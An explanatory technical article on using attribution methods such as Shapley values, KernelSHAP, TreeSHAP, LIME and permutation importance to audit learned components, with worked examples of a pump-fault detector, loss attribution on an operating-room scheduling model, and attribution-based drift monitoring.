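# Auditing learned components in safety-critical systems with attribution methods

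## How attribution methods divide a prediction among its inputs

A learned component is a part of a larger system, trained on data instead of programmed rule by rule. Examples include a fault detector trained on past sensor readings, a driving model trained on camera footage and a risk model trained on hospital records. Attribution methods take one output of such a component and score each input's share in it. Auditors use them because a learned component has no written rules to inspect.

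A deployment is safety-critical when a wrong output can injure people or destroy equipment they depend on. This depends on how the model is used. A pump-fault detector is safety-critical when it is wired to the shutdown circuit of a reactor's cooling pump, but not when it helps a warehouse order spare parts.

The usual evidence for a learned component is its accuracy on cases held out from training. High accuracy does not show which inputs the model relies on, because the held-out cases usually come from the same source as the training cases and contain the same accidental patterns. In a well-known example from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. Its predictions relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers.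 "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this reliance on header words, which would be useless for classifying posts without such headers.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) starts from the observation that many models can fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different inputs. For example, two pump-fault detectors could pass the same acceptance test, one by following vibration and the other by following temperature. A failed temperature sensor would then affect the second detector more than the first.

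### The Shapley value

Suppose a hypothetical pump-fault detector uses vibration and temperature to estimate how likely a fault is, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one pump, the output is 0.10 with neither input known, 0.30 with only vibration known, 0.20 with only temperature known, and 0.80 with both known. Together, the two readings raise the output by 0.70, and an attribution method has to determine how much of that increase to assign to vibration and how much to temperature.

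When vibration and temperature readings together raise a model's prediction from 0.10 to 0.80, the amount each reading adds depends on the order in which they are included. If vibration comes first, it adds 0.20 and temperature then adds 0.50. If temperature comes first, it adds 0.10 and vibration then adds 0.60. A reading's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all such orders. Vibration gets (0.20 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.40 and temperature gets (0.50 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.30, which sum to the total rise of 0.70.

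The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. For a model with a set $D$ of $d$ inputs, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is a coalition, meaning a subset of the inputs that the auditor treats as known, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only those inputs are known. The term in brackets is what input $i$ adds to the coalition's output. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

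The two scores for the pump don't show how much of the output depends on having both readings. On their own, vibration adds 0.20 and temperature adds 0.10, which would bring the output to only 0.40. The other 0.40 appears only when the detector has both readings, and the formula splits it evenly between them. The vibration reading alone lifts the output to 0.30, but an engineer who sees its share of 0.40 might conclude that it would lift the output to 0.50. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) proposed a separate score for each pair of inputs to show these joint effects. With model-agnostic methods, which need only the model's inputs and outputs, pair scores take much more computation than single-input scores.

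In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) justified this average with a uniqueness result from game theory. They considered all methods that explain a prediction as a base value plus one number per input, and they required three properties. The numbers must add up to the model's output. An input that is missing from the case must get zero. If engineers change a model so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, that input's score must not fall. Only the Shapley value meets all three requirements. Lundberg and Lee called the resulting scores SHAP values, and SHAP now refers to a family of methods that compute or estimate them.

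The uniqueness holds only once someone has fixed $v(S)$, and the theorem gives no help with that.

### Simulating an absent input

Most trained models cannot run with an input missing, so an auditor replaces the inputs treated as unknown with values from a set of cases called reference data. To find the detector's output with only vibration known, the auditor keeps the pump's own vibration reading, combines it with the temperature from each of, say, 200 stored records, runs the detector on each combination and averages the 200 outputs. That average is the 0.30 in the example. The 0.10 is the average output when both readings come from the stored records.

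Every score is therefore relative to the reference data. If the reference data are records of healthy pumps, the scores explain why this pump looks different from healthy ones. If the auditor instead uses records of pumps that later failed, the scores explain why it stands out among failures, and they can change sign. The dependence is easiest to see in a linear model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that an input with weight $\beta_i$ gets the score $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ when the auditor draws the absent inputs independently of the known ones, where $\mu_i$ is the input's average in the reference data. An input exactly at that average scores zero, however large its weight.

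*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight variants of the Shapley value that differ only in how they represent absent inputs. Some fix these inputs at zero or at their mean, which takes little computation but makes the results very sensitive to the choice of baseline. Another draws values only from cases for which the model gave a chosen output, so that an auditor could compare a case that raised an alarm with cases that did not.

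Most of the argument in the literature concerns two variants. The marginal version draws the absent inputs from the reference data without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional version draws them given the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

In these formulas, $f$ is the model, $x_S$ holds the known values of the case, and $X_{\bar S}$ is random values of the remaining inputs. If the pump is vibrating hard, the marginal version may pair that vibration with the temperature of a pump at rest, while the conditional version pairs it with temperatures typical of pumps that vibrate hard. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, which is almost never true of sensors on one machine.

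In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) showed the difference with a very small model. Applied to the pump, the model has two vibration channels, A and B, that always agree. Each reads 0 or 1 with equal probability. The detector outputs the value of channel A and ignores B. The following calculation is for a case where both channels read 1.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
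|---|---|---|
| Output with neither channel known | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Output with only A known | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Output with only B known | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Output with both known | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of A | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Share of B | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The two versions assign different credit because of the third row. In the conditional version, knowing B reveals A, so the expected output rises to 1 and B, the copy, gets half the credit. The marginal version gives B none.

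Janzing and colleagues concluded that the conditional version is a mistake. They argued that an auditor who wants to know what an algorithm does with its inputs should change some of them and leave the others as they usually are, as in an experiment, which yields the marginal version. Other researchers objected that the marginal version runs the model on impossible cases, far from anything in its training data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the conditional version as the standard in work on Shapley-based explanation.

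Chen and colleagues argued that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on whether the purpose is to be true to the model or true to the data, and they ran an experiment for each case. In the first, they trained a model on peer-to-peer loans to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by score and set them to their average values one after another, starting with the highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one, because the marginal ranking favoured inputs that the model actually used. In the second, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of those genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had not used.

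An audit of a component is mainly about the component itself, which favours the marginal version. In safety work, it also helps that the marginal version includes input combinations that would be impossible if the sensors were working. For example, a stuck temperature sensor can make a hard-vibrating pump appear as cool as a pump at rest. The conditional version also needs more data. Its distributions are usually unknown, so the auditor has to estimate them, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found the results highly sensitive to sparse data. Faults are rare in most well-run plants, so there is little data on the cases the audit needs to examine.

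The conditional version can still help an auditor who suspects that a model is recovering a forbidden input from permitted ones. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on four inputs and left out body mass index. The conditional scores gave body mass index some importance anyway, because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference.

"SHAP value" can refer to either the conditional or the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation, then approximated it by assuming independent inputs, which amounts to using the marginal version.

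### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for every coalition, and there are $2^d$ of them. Two inputs give four coalitions; twenty give just over a million, and each needs one run of the model per reference record. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the scores from a sample. It exploits the fact that Shapley values are the coefficients of a particular weighted linear regression. The procedure, in the form that Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, analysed, is this:

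1. Find the output with all inputs known and the average output with none known.
2. Draw coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to the kernel weight given below.
3. For each coalition, keep its members at the values of the case, fill the other inputs from the reference data, run the model and average.
4. Fit a linear model, with one on/off variable per input, to these averages. Force the coefficients to sum to the difference between the two outputs of step 1. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

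The kernel weight of a coalition depends only on its size:

$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

With ten inputs, a coalition of one or nine inputs has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. Very small coalitions show the effect of an input nearly on its own, and very large ones show how the prediction changes when that input is removed.

The pump example is small enough to check by hand. The regression finds two coefficients that sum to 0.70 and are as close as possible to 0.20 for vibration alone and 0.10 for temperature alone. The closest fit exceeds both targets by 0.20, giving coefficients of 0.40 and 0.30, which are the exact shares.

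When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, the estimate comes from a sample of them and varies from one run to the next. Covert and Lee repeated the estimate 250 times for one prediction in a census-income dataset and found that nearly all the error was random rather than systematic. They also supplied methods for estimating the uncertainty and deciding how many coalitions to draw, both of which KernelSHAP lacked. They further improved the estimate by evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement, the set of all inputs that it leaves out. This pairing worked well in practice, but the reason was not fully understood until Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, proved that it gives exactly the same estimates as a regression that also includes a term for every pair of inputs.

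When there are few enough inputs for the computing budget to cover every coalition, KernelSHAP evaluates them all, as *RelShap* (2026) describes, and the plain regression returns exact values with no scatter. For larger problems, *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which applies the method to bank stress tests, recommends keeping the fixed sample of coalitions and the regression design on file so that others can reproduce the analysis. An auditor can also repeat the estimate with a fresh sample of coalitions. If two inputs swap places in the ranking, their order depended on which coalitions were sampled.

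Running the model is usually the slowest step, according to Fumagalli and colleagues. With 2,000 coalitions and 100 reference records, one explanation takes 200,000 runs. That is a few minutes for a model that answers in a millisecond and more than two days for one that takes a second. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that model-agnostic explanations for their whole kidney-disease dataset, with 10,745 visits and 333 inputs, would take almost two days of processor time. More recent estimators, several of which *ShapleyOG* (2026) reviews, replace the linear fit with ensembles of trees or other flexible models to get more accuracy from the same number of runs. They estimate the same quantity, which still depends on the reference data.

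TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values without sampling, but only for models built from decision trees. Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm calculates them from the trees' splits and leaf values in polynomial rather than exponential time. Two runs with the same settings give identical scores, but different settings can change the scores. As published in 2019, the software by default computed conditional expectations by following the branches of the trees, with an option to treat the inputs as independent. An audit report should record which method the auditor used.

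### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a year before SHAP, fits a simple model to the audited model's behaviour near one case. The auditor first describes the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as words in a text or patches of an image. The algorithm then makes thousands of copies with random parts switched off and runs the audited model on each. A copy at distance $D$ from the original gets the weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, so closer copies count more. The Lasso, a form of regression that drives small coefficients to zero, then selects at most $K$ parts, and the explanation consists of the coefficients that a weighted least-squares fit gives those parts.

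The method runs the model once for each altered copy of the input. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction from a 1,000-tree model in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

Like KernelSHAP, LIME switches inputs off, runs the model and fits a line, but it uses different weights, and choosing them is a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee showed that with LIME's usual weights the regression does not return Shapley values, so the coefficients may not add up to the prediction, or an input's score may fall even though the model has come to depend on it more. The auditor also chooses the width $\sigma$, which sets how far "near" extends. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case, no straight line will describe it well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested measuring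 how well the line fits the altered copies and showing users the result. Sampling the copies at random adds further uncertainty, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's results.

### Permutation importance

KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and LIME each explain one output, whereas permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on an input across many cases. The auditor computes the model's average error on a test set, shuffles the temperature column so that each pump gets another pump's temperature, and computes the average error again. The increase in error is the importance of temperature. The method comes from Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. Fisher and colleagues express the result as a ratio, where 2 means that the error doubles when the input is shuffled and 1 means that the model does not rely on that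 input.

Shuffling needs no reference data beyond the test set, but it needs the true outcome of every case to measure error. It requires one run per case, per input, per repetition. A test set of 10,000 cases with 20 inputs and five shuffles of each takes a million runs, plus 10,000 for the unshuffled set. Those runs cover the whole component, whereas the 200,000 KernelSHAP runs above cover a single case.

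Duplicate inputs also distort importance scores based on shuffling. If the detector averages channels A and B, which are copies of the same vibration signal, shuffling either one leaves the other to carry half the signal, so each channel looks less important than vibration really is. Shuffling the two together fixes this, and Fisher and colleagues define their measure for groups of inputs as well as for single ones. Shuffling also creates the same implausible combinations of inputs as the marginal Shapley value.

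### Access to the component, and one case against many

| Method | What it explains | What the auditor needs | Runs of the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | One output | Ability to run it; reference data | Coalitions × reference records, per case |
| TreeSHAP | One output | The trees themselves; reference data for the independent-inputs option | None |
| LIME | One output | Ability to run it | One per altered copy, per case |
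| Permutation importance | Average error | Ability to run it; true outcomes | Cases × inputs × shuffles |

Model-agnostic methods are useful in practice because hospitals and plants often buy their components from vendors who do not disclose the internals. TreeSHAP, by contrast, requires access to the trees, and methods for neural networks such as Integrated Gradients require the model's gradients. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from a baseline to the case being explained.

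Sometimes an auditor cannot run the component. Fisher and colleagues faced this with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Using only published scores and criminal records, they worked out how much any model in a broad class could rely on race and sex while still reproducing the scores fairly well. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that some well-performing model in their class relies on those inputs as much as COMPAS does, which they could not check.

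Specialists call an explanation of one output local and a description of the model's general behaviour global (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). Auditors often build a global summary by averaging the absolute sizes of local scores over many cases, because positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel. This average can mislead in safety work. An input that moves the output by 0.50 in one case out of a hundred gets the same average, 0.005, as an input that moves every output by 0.005, but only the first is likely to trigger a shutdown. Lundberg and colleagues plotted every individual score instead of an average, and in a study of mortality in the United States, the plots revealed risk factors with rare but large effects.

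The methods can also contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They trace much of this disagreement to the methods' differing assumptions, and they hold that every attribution method makes some. A disagreement between KernelSHAP and LIME therefore does not prove that either program is broken, because the two measure slightly different things. Agreement between them is weaker evidence if both used the same reference data.

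### What moved the prediction, what made it wrong, and what caused the failure

Suppose the detector's output of 0.80 stops the pump, and technicians take it apart and find nothing wrong. The shares of 0.40 and 0.30 are still correct. They would have been the same if the technicians had found a ruined bearing, because the calculation does not use the pump's true condition. An auditor can learn from the shares what moved the output away from its reference level, but not whether it should have moved.

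To find out what made the output wrong, an auditor has to use the true outcome, through either loss attribution or an error model. Loss attribution divides the model's error, instead of its prediction, among the inputs. An error model is a second model trained to predict where the first one errs. An input can contribute a lot to the prediction but little to the error. For example, a vibration reading that raises the output equally on sound and faulty pumps will dominate the prediction scores, although the mistakes may come from a temperature sensor that drifts in summer.

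Neither calculation identifies what caused the failure in the world. Janzing and colleagues describe inputs as causes, but they distinguish the true properties of an object from the numbers fed into the algorithm, and their causal claim covers only the path from those numbers to the output. Sarpong and Commey add that most attribution methods measure association relative to the chosen reference data, and that a causal reading needs assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state. How far SHAP values can support such a reading is still disputed. The pump's high vibration reading might come from a worn bearing, a loose sensor bracket or a new compressor on the same floor. The detector receives the same number in all three cases and vibration gets the same share, so someone has to inspect the pump to find the cause.

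## Attributing the errors of an operating-room scheduling model

Using loss attribution to monitor a running model goes back to 2019, when Lundberg and colleagues tried it on a model that predicts how long a hospital procedure will last. The journal version, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues), appeared in January 2020. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) credit Lundberg's team as the first to use explanations to detect changes in a model.

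The data covered 147,000 procedures with 2,185 inputs each. The researchers trained the model on the first year and then ran it on the next three years, as if the hospital had put it into service. The records already contained the true durations, so the researchers could calculate the error on every procedure.

Scheduling is not safety-critical in itself. If the model underestimates how long a procedure will take, the next patient waits and the staff go home late. The method also works for safety-critical components because it needs only the inputs, the output and the true outcome, and because the same kinds of fault occur elsewhere. If a maintenance crew reconnects two vibration sensors the wrong way round, a pump-fault detector receives swapped inputs, just as a scheduling model does when two room labels are swapped. However, outcomes are scarcer for the pump-fault detector. A hospital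 knows the duration of every procedure by the end of the day, whereas most pumps go for months without a fault.

### Replacing the prediction with the loss

A loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is, such as the squared difference between the predicted and the actual duration. Loss attribution keeps the Shapley formula but redefines $v(S)$ as the average loss, instead of the average output, when the model knows only the inputs in $S$:

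$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L\bigl(y,\,f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $y$ is the true outcome of the case and $L$ is the loss. The auditor fills in the absent inputs from the reference data as before, but compares each output with $y$, not with the outcomes in the reference records, and averages the losses. The shares add up to the loss on the case minus the average loss when all the inputs come from the reference data. A share is negative if the input reduced the error and positive if it increased it.

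The auditor must average the losses, not the outputs. If two reference records lead to predictions of 3 and 7 hours for a procedure that took 5, the average prediction is correct, but each prediction is 2 hours off and the average squared error is 4.

Suppose a model predicts a procedure's length by adding two inputs, the surgeon's estimate of the operating time and an allowance for anaesthesia. If the estimate is 5 hours and the allowance is 2, the model predicts 7 hours. If the procedure takes 5 hours, the squared error is 4.

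If the reference is a blank record with zeros for both inputs, the loss with neither input known is 25. Adding the estimate first lowers the loss to 0, and then adding the allowance raises it to 4. In the opposite order, the allowance lowers the loss from 25 to 9, and the estimate then lowers it to 4. Averaging over the two orders gives the estimate a share of (−25 − 5) / 2 = −15 and the allowance a share of (−16 + 4) / 2 = −6. The allowance appears to have helped because its share is negative, even though the prediction would have been perfect without it.

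The result changes if the reference is a procedure with the same 5-hour estimate and no allowance. The model predicts 5 hours for that record, which matches the true duration of the case, so the starting loss is 0. The estimate is the same in both records, so it gets a share of 0, and the allowance gets the whole error of 4. If the reference instead has a 3-hour estimate and a 2-hour allowance, the estimate gets the whole error.

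| Reference (estimate, allowance) | Loss, neither known | Loss, only estimate known | Loss, only allowance known | Loss, both known | Share of estimate | Share of allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 9 | 4 | −15 | −6 |
| (5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| (3, 2) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | +4 | 0 |

All the shares in the table are correct. With the blank record, they measure how much each input improved on having no information, and almost any input with some relation to the outcome scores well. With the other two records, they measure the differences between this procedure and one the model would have predicted correctly. There are many such procedures, and the calculation cannot show whether the surgeon overestimated by two hours or the patient needed no allowance.

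An auditor looking for the source of an error should choose reference records that resemble the case in every respect except the ones under suspicion. If the model predicts too long a time for a heart operation, other heart operations are a better reference than the hospital's whole caseload. The reference records must also be free of the suspected fault. If they all contain the same unnecessary time allowance, the attribution method will assign that allowance a share of zero.

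Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, showed how much the choice of reference affects explanations of a model that predicts death within fifteen years. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, his age and sex dominated the explanation. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer contributed, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. To make the choice of reference less arbitrary, they sorted the training cases into eight clusters by age and sex and used the cluster nearest to the person. When they hid inputs in order of their scores, the scores from the matched cluster identified the inputs that mattered among older men better than the scores from the general population did. The study attributed predictions, but attributions of losses depend on the reference in the same way.

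For routine monitoring, a broad reference such as a sample of the training year is easier to maintain, and its weakness matters less if the auditor compares each input's share with its past values. For example, a share of −6 for the allowance may be a concern if it used to average −10. This comparison works only if the reference records stay the same, because replacing them can shift the shares even when the model and the hospital have not changed.

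### What the monitoring plots revealed

A monitoring plot shows one input over time. Each point is one procedure, with its date on the horizontal axis and the input's share of the loss on the vertical axis. Lundberg and colleagues used such plots to find a fault they had planted, a fault nobody had noticed, and a gradual change in medical practice.

The labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 were deliberately swapped starting two-thirds of the way through the data, to imitate a common software error in which two columns change places. The swap was not visible in the model's total loss, but the plot for the room 6 input showed a clear change in the loss shares where the swap began.

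The total loss can hide such a fault. If room 6 handled 3% of the procedures and the swap raised their average error by a fifth, the total would rise by only 0.6%, which is easily lost among ordinary fluctuations. The plot for room 6 leaves out most of the fluctuation that comes from other inputs. Hospitals can also monitor the inputs, for example by counting the procedures in each room. The researchers pointed out that these counts would miss a swap between two equally busy rooms, because both would stay the same.

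The second fault was a real one that nobody had known about. Soon after the simulated deployment began, the loss share of the general-anaesthesia input rose sharply and then fell back. The researchers traced the spike to a temporary configuration problem in the electronic medical records, which had affected a subset of procedures.

The third finding concerned an input for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. This input lowered the loss during the training year and early in the deployment, but its benefit then shrank until it was making the predictions worse. The data were correct, but the model was still applying what it had learned from the training year. New technology and staffing changes had since changed how long atrial-fibrillation ablations took, in which doctors destroy small areas of heart tissue to restore a normal rhythm.

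The study gives less guidance on how an auditor would find such plots among 2,185 inputs. Its methods section includes no rule for choosing which inputs to examine and no correction for the number of inputs. The only significance test there is a t-test on atrial-fibrillation cases, which the researchers ran after seeing the trend. An auditor who tested every input once at the usual 5% level would get about 109 false alarms if nothing had changed. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a threshold of about 0.00002 per input. Repeating the tests every month would require an even stricter threshold.

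The researchers found a cause outside the model for both of the problems they had not planted, so neither was probably a statistical accident. But they did not report how many other plots looked alarming and turned out to have no explanation, so the study provides no false-alarm rate. It also doesn't measure how often an auditor would find faults without knowing where to look, because there was only one planted fault and the researchers knew which plot to check. The study does show that real faults can appear on these plots, including one that the hospital had missed.

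### Model-agnostic loss shares and faster approximations

An auditor who can only run the component can still attribute its losses. The auditor writes a short program that takes the inputs, runs the component, compares the output with the true outcome and returns the loss, and then applies KernelSHAP to this program as if it were the model. The auditor can use any loss, including one that penalises a missed fault a hundred times more than a false alarm.

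The obstacle is computing time. At the earlier KernelSHAP estimate of 200,000 runs per case, explaining all 147,000 procedures would take 29 billion runs, or about 340 days if each run took a millisecond. Even that many runs would be too few for the operating-room data, because the estimate assumes 2,000 coalitions per case, and a regression on 2,000 coalitions cannot determine shares for 2,185 inputs. The auditor would have to explain only a sample of procedures or combine related inputs into groups.

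Other model-agnostic methods have similar limits. *SAGE* divides a model's average loss over a whole dataset among its inputs, rather than its loss on one case. *Model independent feature attributions* (2021) compared it with SHAP values of the loss in a simulation where the relation between inputs and outcome changed after deployment. The simulated model had 50 inputs, but for this comparison the researchers set all but four to zero to keep the SAGE calculation manageable.

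Lundberg and colleagues avoided the cost because their model consisted of decision trees. TreeSHAP gave them the shares of the prediction quickly, and they converted these into approximate shares of the loss. Chen and colleagues later set out the conversion as a general rule. For a single reference record $r$, it multiplies every prediction share by the same factor:

$$\phi_i^{\text{loss}}=\phi_i^{\text{prediction}}\cdot\frac{L(y,f(x))-L(y,f(r))}{f(x)-f(r)}$$

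The factor is the change in loss divided by the change in the prediction. If there are several reference records, the auditor applies the rule to each and averages the results.

In the example with the blank reference record, the prediction shares are 5 for the estimate and 2 for the allowance. The loss falls by 21 while the prediction rises by 7, so the factor is −3 and the loss shares are −15 and −6. These equal the exact Shapley values, as they always do when the model only adds its inputs, the loss is the squared error and the two predictions differ. With the absolute error, which is 5 for the blank record and 2 for the case, the exact shares are −3 for the estimate and 0 for the allowance. The rule gives about −2.1 and −0.9, so it wrongly attributes part of the fall in loss to the allowance.

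For any one reference record, the rule also gives loss shares of the same sign to all the inputs that raised the prediction, so an auditor cannot tell from the shares whether an input should have raised it. If the case and the reference record receive the same prediction, the rule sets every share to zero, even when two inputs had large effects in opposite directions. Averaging over many reference records reduces both problems but does not remove them.

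In exchange, the rule is fast. When Chen and colleagues used it to explain the losses of a mortality model trained on NHANES, a large American health survey, it ran about a hundred times faster than KernelSHAP, LIME and an older sampling method called IME. To check the scores, they hid the inputs to which the method attributed the error, and the average loss fell. It did not fall when they chose the inputs by their prediction shares instead.

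They also trained the model on data from 1999 to 2008 and then planted a fault by recording body weight in pounds instead of kilograms for everyone surveyed from 2011 to 2014. The prediction shares for those years were skewed but had much the same general shape as in the training data, and the researchers doubted that anyone would have noticed the fault without colouring the points by survey year. The model treated higher weight as protective, so the inflated weights made it predict survival more confidently. The fault was visible in the loss shares of people who had died, because those predictions were wrong. It was hard to see among people who had survived, because the error only made correct predictions more confident.

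This matters for components that watch for rare failures. If a drifting sensor makes the pump detector more confident that every pump is healthy, the detector's loss falls on the healthy pumps and rises only on the few faulty ones. The auditor therefore needs separate plots for faulty and healthy pumps, and the faulty-pump plot, which would reveal the problem, will have few points.

The survey data also contained a change that nobody had planted. Blood lead had much higher loss shares in the later surveys than in the training years, although its prediction shares looked similar in both periods. Hiding blood lead in the ten most affected cases of each period confirmed that it harmed the predictions more in the later period.

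The fast rule does not guarantee the properties that make Shapley values unique, so Chen and colleagues recommend it for debugging and for finding leads. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running an exact method to completion or using a model that people can understand directly. In an audit, the fast rule could screen all the cases, and KernelSHAP could recheck the few inputs and dates that look suspicious.

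### When the true outcome arrives late or never

The main objection to loss attribution is that it cannot begin until the true outcome is known. A hospital learns a procedure's duration within hours, but a prediction of death within fifteen years can take fifteen years to check. Sometimes the outcome is never observed, as when the detector's alarm stops a pump and technicians replace its bearing as a precaution, so nobody learns whether the pump would have failed.

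One answer is to monitor the attributions of the predictions, which need no outcomes. Mougan and colleagues developed a test for this, and Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, extended the experiments. The test works as follows:

1. Compute the attributions for held-out cases from the same period as the training data, and for the new cases.
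2. Mark each set of attributions as old or new.
3. Train a second model, usually a logistic regression, to tell old from new.
4. Measure how well it does on cases kept out of its own training, using the AUC. This is the probability that it ranks a random new case above a random old one.

An AUC near 0.5 means that the second model does no better than chance, so the audited model is using its inputs much as before. A higher AUC signals a change, and the coefficients of the logistic regression indicate which inputs account for it.

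Testing the inputs directly would be simpler, but it can raise a false alarm when an input that the model ignores changes. Testing the attributions avoids this because the ignored input's attribution stays at zero. Testing only the predictions can miss changes that cancel out. In one of Mougan Navarro's examples, the model adds two inputs, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. When the inputs exchange ranges, the predictions keep the same distribution but the attributions change.

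In another example, two inputs became correlated, with a coefficient of 0.2, while each input's own distribution stayed the same. The outcome depended on their product. With 50,000 cases, separate tests of the two inputs detected no significant change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but tests of their attributions detected the shift, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

Mougan Navarro compared the attribution test with seven alternatives in two experiments. The first gradually strengthened the correlation between two simulated inputs. The second used census income data and gradually added people from a group absent from the training data. The table gives the correlation between each test's signal and the size of the change, where 1 is ideal.

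| What the test monitors | Simulated correlation | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, trained classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Predictions, Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, trained classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
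| Importance ranking of the inputs | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Uncertainty of the model | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Attributions, trained classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The attribution test did well throughout, but its lead was small. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another, did almost as well using the predictions alone. In the new-group experiment, a plain test of the inputs did slightly better than the attribution test. The stronger argument for attributions is that they help locate the change. Mougan Navarro trained an income model on 2014 data from California and applied it to 2018 data from across the country. The difference was largest in Puerto Rico, and the test attributed it mainly to place of birth.

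These correlations measure how closely a signal follows the size of a change in the data, but a safety auditor needs to know whether the model's error has increased. The AUC also has no natural alarm threshold. For the same change in the data, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 depending on the types of audited model and second model.

The test cannot detect concept shift, a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. If the model and the distribution of its inputs stay the same, so does the distribution of the attributions, however wrong the predictions have become. Mougan Navarro proves this limitation with an example, and Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that no method is guaranteed to detect a decline in accuracy without outcomes or further assumptions.

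Because of this limitation, the test would have missed one of the operating-room findings, the atrial-fibrillation drift. The drift came from a change in how long the procedures took, so patients with the same records would have received the same predictions and attributions as before. The test would probably have caught the anaesthesia fault if the configuration problem changed the recorded values, although a plain check of the inputs might have caught it too.

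The test was not certain to detect the room swap. If the model added a fixed amount for each room and both rooms were equally busy, the swap would leave the distribution of each room's attributions unchanged. A logistic regression relies on differences in average attributions, so it would not detect the swap. In the example with correlated inputs, the test succeeded because the model multiplied the inputs, which made their average attributions depend on the correlation between them.

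Another way to monitor a model without outcomes is to track its uncertainty. In *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, Mougan and Nielsen (2023) estimated this uncertainty by retraining on resampled data and used SHAP values to find the inputs that contributed to it. Uncertainty was among the weaker signals in Mougan Navarro's later comparison (see table), but that comparison again measured sensitivity to changes in the data, not to errors.

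Some researchers claim that attributions give early warning of drift because they change before accuracy does, but the evidence for this in *A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework with integrated explainable AI* (2026) is poor. The paper studies a model that detects network intrusions, using data divided into ten consecutive windows with artificial drift added from the fifth onwards. It reports that the importance of the inputs had already shifted in the third window, two windows before accuracy fell. The drift did not exist yet at that point, so it cannot have caused the shift. The paper also trains a new model for each window, and two models trained on different data can rank their inputs differently even when nothing is wrong.

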